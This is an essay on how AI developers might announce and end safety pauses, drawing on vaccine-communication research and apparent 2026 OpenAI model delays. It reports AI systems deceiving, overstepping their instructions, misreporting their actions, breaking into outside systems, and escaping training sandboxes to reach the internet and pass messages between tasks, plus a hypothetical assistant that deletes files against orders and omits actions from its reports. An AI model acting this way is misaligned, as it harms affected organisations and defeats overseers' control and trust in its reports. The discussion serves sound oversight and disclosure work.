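OpenAI did delay models on its own in 2026, so the table must leave something out. A developer that releases a hazardous model may face lawsuits or lose staff, as Freedman suggested. A developer that delays may also gain trust that its rivals don't share, but only if people know which company delayed.

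Let C be the cost of a delay, T the value to each developer of the rise in trust in the industry, and G the benefits that go only to the developer that delays. Suppose that auditors test every model against a shared safety threshold, and that a developer that releases a failing model must pay a penalty F. If auditors catch a fraction p of these releases, delaying a failing model pays when

G + pF > C − T.

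In the table, C − T is 2. If G is zero and auditors catch every violation, any penalty above 2 is enough to deter violations. If they catch only half, the penalty must be above 4. Embedded evaluators could therefore make a modest penalty effective by raising p, the chance of catching a violation.

Another way to change the payoffs is to reduce C. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and other developers should then pause related work until they have suitable safeguards. The developer that found the problem would lose fewer customers because its rivals couldn't use the time to get ahead. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

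T is the most uncertain part of the calculation because nobody has measured how a release delay affects trust in other AI companies. T could be negative if the delay makes people more afraid of AI in general. If T were −1, the penalty and private benefits together would have to exceed 6.

An agreement among American companies also leaves out Chinese developers. If a delay lasts longer than the American lead over them, C could rise sharply, and penalties that worked for a short delay might no longer be enough.

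## How should a pause be announced, explained and ended?

A developer should announce a pause itself, give the numbers behind it, and say in advance what would end it. Experiments support disclosing bad news early and plainly, while the advice about ending a pause comes mostly from what happened after real pauses. However, people become less willing to use a product when they learn about its drawbacks.

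### The price of openness

Petersen, Bor and colleagues, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), tested how disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks affects trust and willingness to be vaccinated. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read vague information about a vaccine, and others read specific information about either its good or its bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

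So an organisation that says little may damage its reputation without helping its product. An AI developer might gain less from openness than a health authority, because the developer profits from the product it describes. The experiments also measured participants' attitudes soon after they read the material, not after weeks of news coverage.

Two British experiments found a smaller benefit. In the first, described by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 adults read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. One was a persuasive text adapted from the health service's website, and the others were balanced texts that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced texts about as trustworthy as the persuasive one. In the second, on nuclear power, readers found the balanced approach more trustworthy.

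Openness need not do much harm either. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, The Communication Initiative's summary of two University of Cambridge experiments, reports that plain information had only a limited effect on people's intentions to get vaccinated.

### Before the pause

A developer should publish its safety thresholds before it has a model that might cross them, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing them to fit its decision. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before it built Astra.

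OpenAI also slowed Astra on suspicion alone, 25 days before it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. A threshold works best if developers can start a pause on suspicion but need evidence to end it.

Thresholds fail when they don't cover the hazard that arises. OpenAI's detailed definition of dangerous hacking ability did little to explain why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, whose main problems were deception and overstepping its instructions. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A threshold can also be too vague to check. For example, OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number.

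### The first announcement

Researchers use the phrase "stealing thunder" for disclosing bad news about yourself before anyone else does. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that damaging evidence in mock trials hurt a side less if its own lawyer brought it up first. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people thought a company more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when somebody else did. People who found the company more credible also tended to think the crisis less severe.

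These experiments compared two ways for the same news to come out, so they are good evidence that a developer should announce a delay before a newspaper does, but not that it would gain by revealing something that would otherwise have stayed secret. The advantage of disclosing first also depends on people not seeing the disclosure as a trick. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams found that the advantage shrank when the opposing lawyer explained the tactic to jurors. AI developers have many rivals and critics who could do the same.

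An early announcement also comes when the developer knows least. During the AstraZeneca suspensions, Australian vaccination researcher Julie Leask advised authorities to give early and frequent updates but avoid reassurance that seems to dismiss people's concerns (*Restoring confidence after the covid-19 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause*, 2021). This is expert opinion rather than an experimental result.

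#### How many events, and out of how many?

When the US authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, the CDC's web page described six reports of blood clots as "a small number of reports." In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed this text to 557 unvaccinated Americans and asked them to guess how many reports there were. One group was limited to people who felt neutral or negative about COVID-19 vaccines, while the other was open to any unvaccinated adult.

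| | Neutral or negative group (271 people) | General group (286 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed 100 or more cases | 69% | 47% |
| Guessed 10 or more deaths | 65% | 45% |
| Less confident in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine's safety | 47% | 49% |
| No change in confidence in COVID-19 vaccines generally | 67% | 68% |
| Found the text clear and easy to read | 85% | 85% |

Americans had received nearly 7 million doses, so six cases meant fewer than one per million, and a hundred would have meant about 14 per million. Readers guessed wrongly because the text left out the number, not because it was hard to understand. Most answered at least six of seven comprehension questions correctly or came close.

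Mishra and Dexter asked people how they would have felt without the pause, which is less misleading than asking directly whether their attitude had changed. But they recruited online volunteers who did not represent the country. They also didn't give anyone a version with the true number, so although the study shows that the vague phrase misled readers, it doesn't show that a number would have maintained their confidence.

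An announcement should give the number of cases together with the total they came from. "Six cases" could be alarming or trivial, depending on whether seven thousand or seven million people took the vaccine. For an AI model, the total is usually a number of tests, which developers often choose for their difficulty. The developer should describe those tests, because a 3% failure rate on the hardest tasks does not mean that 3% of customers' requests will go wrong.

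#### What is known, unknown and unaffected

Admitting uncertainty early can protect confidence later. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 people information about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Including an uncertainty range for its safety and effectiveness did not make people less willing to take it. When participants later learned that the results were worse than expected but within that range, the earlier warning partly protected their confidence in the vaccine.

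But the uncertainty has to be real. University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans on the CDC's information about vaccines and autism. In 2025 the agency switched from stressing the scientific consensus to stressing uncertainty, although the research is fairly clear. The new wording made people more sceptical. A developer that doesn't know why a model misbehaves should therefore say so, but it shouldn't describe a hazard as a mere possibility after its tests have confirmed it.

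Missing information can also make people suspicious. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and 61% felt key information was missing. People can misjudge why they hold an attitude, so these figures probably overstate how much better communication would have helped.

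People who already use a related product need to know whether the pause affects them. In Mishra and Dexter's general group, only 42% correctly answered a question about how people already vaccinated should watch for symptoms. An AI developer announcing a delay should likewise say whether the models on sale have the same fault and whether customers need to do anything. OpenAI gave a helpful clarification of this kind in August, when it said that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

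#### Who is responsible, and who is checking?

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs argued that an organisation should match its response to how responsible people think it is for a crisis. In his situational crisis communication theory, an organisation can deny responsibility if it is the victim of a false rumour, or play down its role if the crisis was an accident. If it could have prevented the crisis, it should apologise or compensate those affected.

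Tests of the theory support only part of it. For *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis* (2010), Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke gave each of 316 consumers one of nine stories, covering every combination of three types of crisis and three types of response. Preventable crises damaged reputations most, and apologising or compensating repaired them most. But matching the response to the crisis made no significant difference. In a meta-analysis, Ma and Zhan (2016) found that an organisation's reputation was much more closely linked to how much people blamed it than to whether its response matched the crisis.

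An AI developer should therefore accept responsibility in plain words, since it built the model. It need not apologise for catching a fault before release, which is what its tests are for. If its agents have already broken into another company's systems, it should apologise to that company and repair the damage, not just announce a delay.

The announcement should also name the person who decided on the delay and an outside body that will run its own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute did on Mythos. In August OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" but did not name them, so readers could not ask them what they had found. Naming an outside tester can backfire if the developer pays for the work and can suppress the report.

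### While the pause lasts

People tend to fill a long silence with rumours, so the first announcement should give the date of the next update. OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident "in the coming weeks". That helps, but a date would have let people see whether the company kept its word. A developer that isn't ready or has nothing to report by the promised date should still publish a short update, because missing the deadline would break a small promise when people are looking for signs of dishonesty.

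Resumption criteria tell people what the developer is waiting for. The evidence for them is indirect and comes from vaccination. Willingness to be vaccinated recovered in and around Luxembourg after the European regulator finished a review the public knew about, whereas Japan's suspension of its HPV recommendation continued long after experts had finished their review. On 18 August OpenAI said its largest training run would wait until it had "more evidence of alignment". This gave a reason to wait but no criterion for resuming, because nobody outside the company could tell how much more evidence would be enough.

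Criteria for ending a pause can fail in two ways. A developer might train the model to pass the particular tests it failed, a risk Fazl Barez warned about after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. New tests chosen by outsiders reduce this risk. The developer might also find its own criterion too strict and quietly drop it. It can reduce that risk by promising to explain any change to the criterion before it restarts.

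### Publishing what changed

A notice that ends a pause should say what was wrong, what the developer changed, how the new version performed and what problems remain. OpenAI did much of this for Astra on 1 September. It gave test results for Astra and for the model it was already selling, said it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs, and warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. By its figures, about one in 12 attempts to trick Astra into helping with hacking still worked.

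OpenAI's text gave percentages without the number of tests behind them. This matters most when the result is zero. If a model misbehaves in none of n tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n,

with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 50 tests are compatible with a true rate of 6%, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of only 0.1%. Astra's clean record in the test modelled on the Hugging Face attack was clearly an improvement on its predecessor's, but readers would need the number of tests to judge how rare break-in attempts had become.

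Fixing the problem doesn't guarantee that people will return. Leask reports that the share of young children vaccinated against flu in Western Australia fell from 45.5% in 2009 to 7.9% in 2010, the year of the suspension. It recovered to only 17.3% in 2011, although by then the programme was using vaccines without the increased risk of seizures. Parents may not have distinguished between brands.

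### Announcing an imaginary delay

Suppose that a company is about to release Heron, an AI assistant for office work, and finds that it ignores instructions. A typical announcement might read:

> We are delaying the release of Heron out of an abundance of caution. A small number of internal tests raised concerns, and we hold ourselves to the highest standards. Safety is our top priority, and we look forward to sharing more soon.

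Readers can't tell from this what Heron did, how often it did it or whether the company's other products do the same. A better version would be:

> We are postponing Heron, an office assistant that we had planned to release on 12 May. In 30 of 1,000 test tasks, all using simulated accounts, Heron sent messages or deleted files after the user had told it not to. Our limit, which we published in January, is 1 in 1,000. Robin, the model our customers use now, did this once in the same 1,000 tasks. Robin stays on sale, and customers don't need to do anything. We don't yet know why Heron ignores instructions, or how often it would do so in everyday work. Our staff have stopped using Heron, but we are still training it on computers with no internet connection. Our head of safety made the decision to postpone. The Harbour Institute, a laboratory that we pay but whose reports we can't edit, will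 test the next version. We will release Heron only if it ignores an instruction in no more than 1 of 1,000 new tasks that Harbour has chosen. We will post an update on 2 June, whether or not we have made progress.

If the company fixes the problem, it could end the delay like this:

> We will release Heron on 7 July. Its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks even when it ignored an instruction. We have removed that reward, and Heron now asks before it deletes a file or writes to someone new. Harbour gave the new version 1,000 tasks, and it ignored an instruction in 1. An earlier version ignored an instruction in 6 and failed the test on 9 June. Harbour has published both reports. Two problems remain. In about 1 task in 50, Heron asks for permission it doesn't need. In 4 of the 1,000 tasks, its final report left out something it had done, and our limit doesn't cover such omissions.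 In October we will publish how often customers have reported either problem.

The failed attempt in June belongs in the notice because repeated testing makes it easier to pass by luck. If Heron's true failure rate is r, its chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks is about

e^(−1000r) × (1 + 1000r).

At the original rate of 3%, Heron would have practically no chance of passing. At 0.5%, five times the limit, it would have a 4% chance. But a company that tested such a model ten times would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one pass, and could then publish only that result. The rule would also fail some good models, since one that ignores exactly 1 instruction in 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

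Nobody has tested these notices on readers. Petersen, Bor and colleagues' results suggest that the detailed announcement should earn the company more trust than the vague one, but it could make people warier of Heron. Giving a number can make a problem seem smaller or larger than readers had guessed. Six blood clots were far fewer than most readers of the CDC's page imagined, but 30 failures in 1,000 may be more than people would infer from "a small number of internal tests". The detailed version is also much longer, and in the mobile phone experiments the longest explanation of precautions raised perceived risk on one measure. The company should therefore put the main facts in the first few sentences, which are all that most news reports will use.

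### What OpenAI published about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI commented on GPT-6.1 only after The Wall Street Journal had reported its decision. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other on accurately reporting what it had done. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the unauthorised behaviour.

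The table compares these statements with OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and the detailed notice about Heron.

| | Heron (imaginary) | Astra, 7 August | GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who broke the news | The company | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal |
| Standard | A published number | A published definition | "The bar", not defined |
| Test results | 30 in 1,000, against 1 for the current model | "Cannot rule out" a Critical rating | Worse than its predecessor on two evaluations |
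| Outside checks | A named laboratory | Agencies and organisations, not named | None mentioned |
| How the delay would end | A test result, with a date for the next update | Once OpenAI had suitable safeguards | OpenAI dropped the model |

OpenAI was specific about the kind of fault in GPT-6.1, and its comparison with the previous model was useful to people who already used that one. But Barez told Science Media Centre that the company had not publicly said what it meant by scope and authorisation. An example of each fault would have helped, as would the failure rates of both models. Without the rates, people couldn't tell whether GPT-6.1 was slightly or much worse than a model OpenAI was still selling.

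Because OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, the launch of GPT-6.2 in November was the closest thing to a resumption notice. Customers needed to see both models' scores side by side on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had failed. These were best placed near the top of the launch announcement, which most people would read before a technical document. OpenAI instead put its safety and alignment section second to last, just before the prices.

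### Details that would help attackers

A developer that has found a way for its model to hack a browser can't publish the method. It can still publish how many flaws the model found, how serious they were, who has confirmed them and when it expects to release the details. This information gives attackers little help, because they mainly need to know which software has the flaw and how to exploit it.

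On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during a test, and that OpenAI was telling the software's maintainers. It didn't describe the flaws, but it said the test involved V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, which gave attackers some idea where to look. Even a careful summary can give something away, so a developer should ask the maintainers to read it before publication.

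Developers have less reason for secrecy once they have fixed a weakness. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained how the company had strengthened the isolated computers on which it trains models, and how it had used its strongest models to attack them. The models had found ways to escape from protected virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. Publishing the types of weakness lets other developers look for the same ones.

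A dishonest developer could withhold details to hide an exaggerated claim or an embarrassing mistake. Outside testers with full access can check for this. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of its confidential report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When it releases the report later, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text is the same, though this doesn't prove that the report was true.

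Security never justifies hiding whether anyone was harmed, whether customers are at risk now, or whether the model is still in use inside the company. Cruise failed to tell officials that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, and withholding that fact had no security benefit.

### Delays nobody would have noticed

Developers often postpone a model before they have announced a release date. OpenAI had not published one for Astra, so it could have delayed the model in August without announcing the delay.

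The practical argument for announcing such a delay is that the news may come out anyway. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September 2026 that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had failed to disclose. Employees also talk to journalists, as they did for Mills's article on OpenAI and Anthropic. If announcing a delay would lower trust in a developer by 2 points, and being caught hiding it would lower trust by 10, staying silent is better on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A developer with thousands of employees can rarely be confident that the chance is that low.

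This calculation covers only the developer's interests. Even if nobody would find out that the developer had hidden a hazard, the public may need to know about it, for example because other companies are about to release models with the same abilities.

Developers shouldn't announce every postponement. Models often fail tests during development, and people would find it hard to tell a stream of warnings from advertising. They might also stop paying attention, as Eiser and White expected people to do after several false alarms.

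A reasonable rule would be to announce a delay immediately if the model has harmed someone outside the company, crossed a published threshold, or missed a release date that customers were relying on. The developer could list all other safety delays in a regular report, with the reason for each and its length. A complete list would stop the developer from publicising only the delays that make it look careful or its models look powerful. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could confirm that the list was complete. The developer should publish the rule before needing to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has a section on incident response and disclosure, and a policy like this would be a natural place for the rule.
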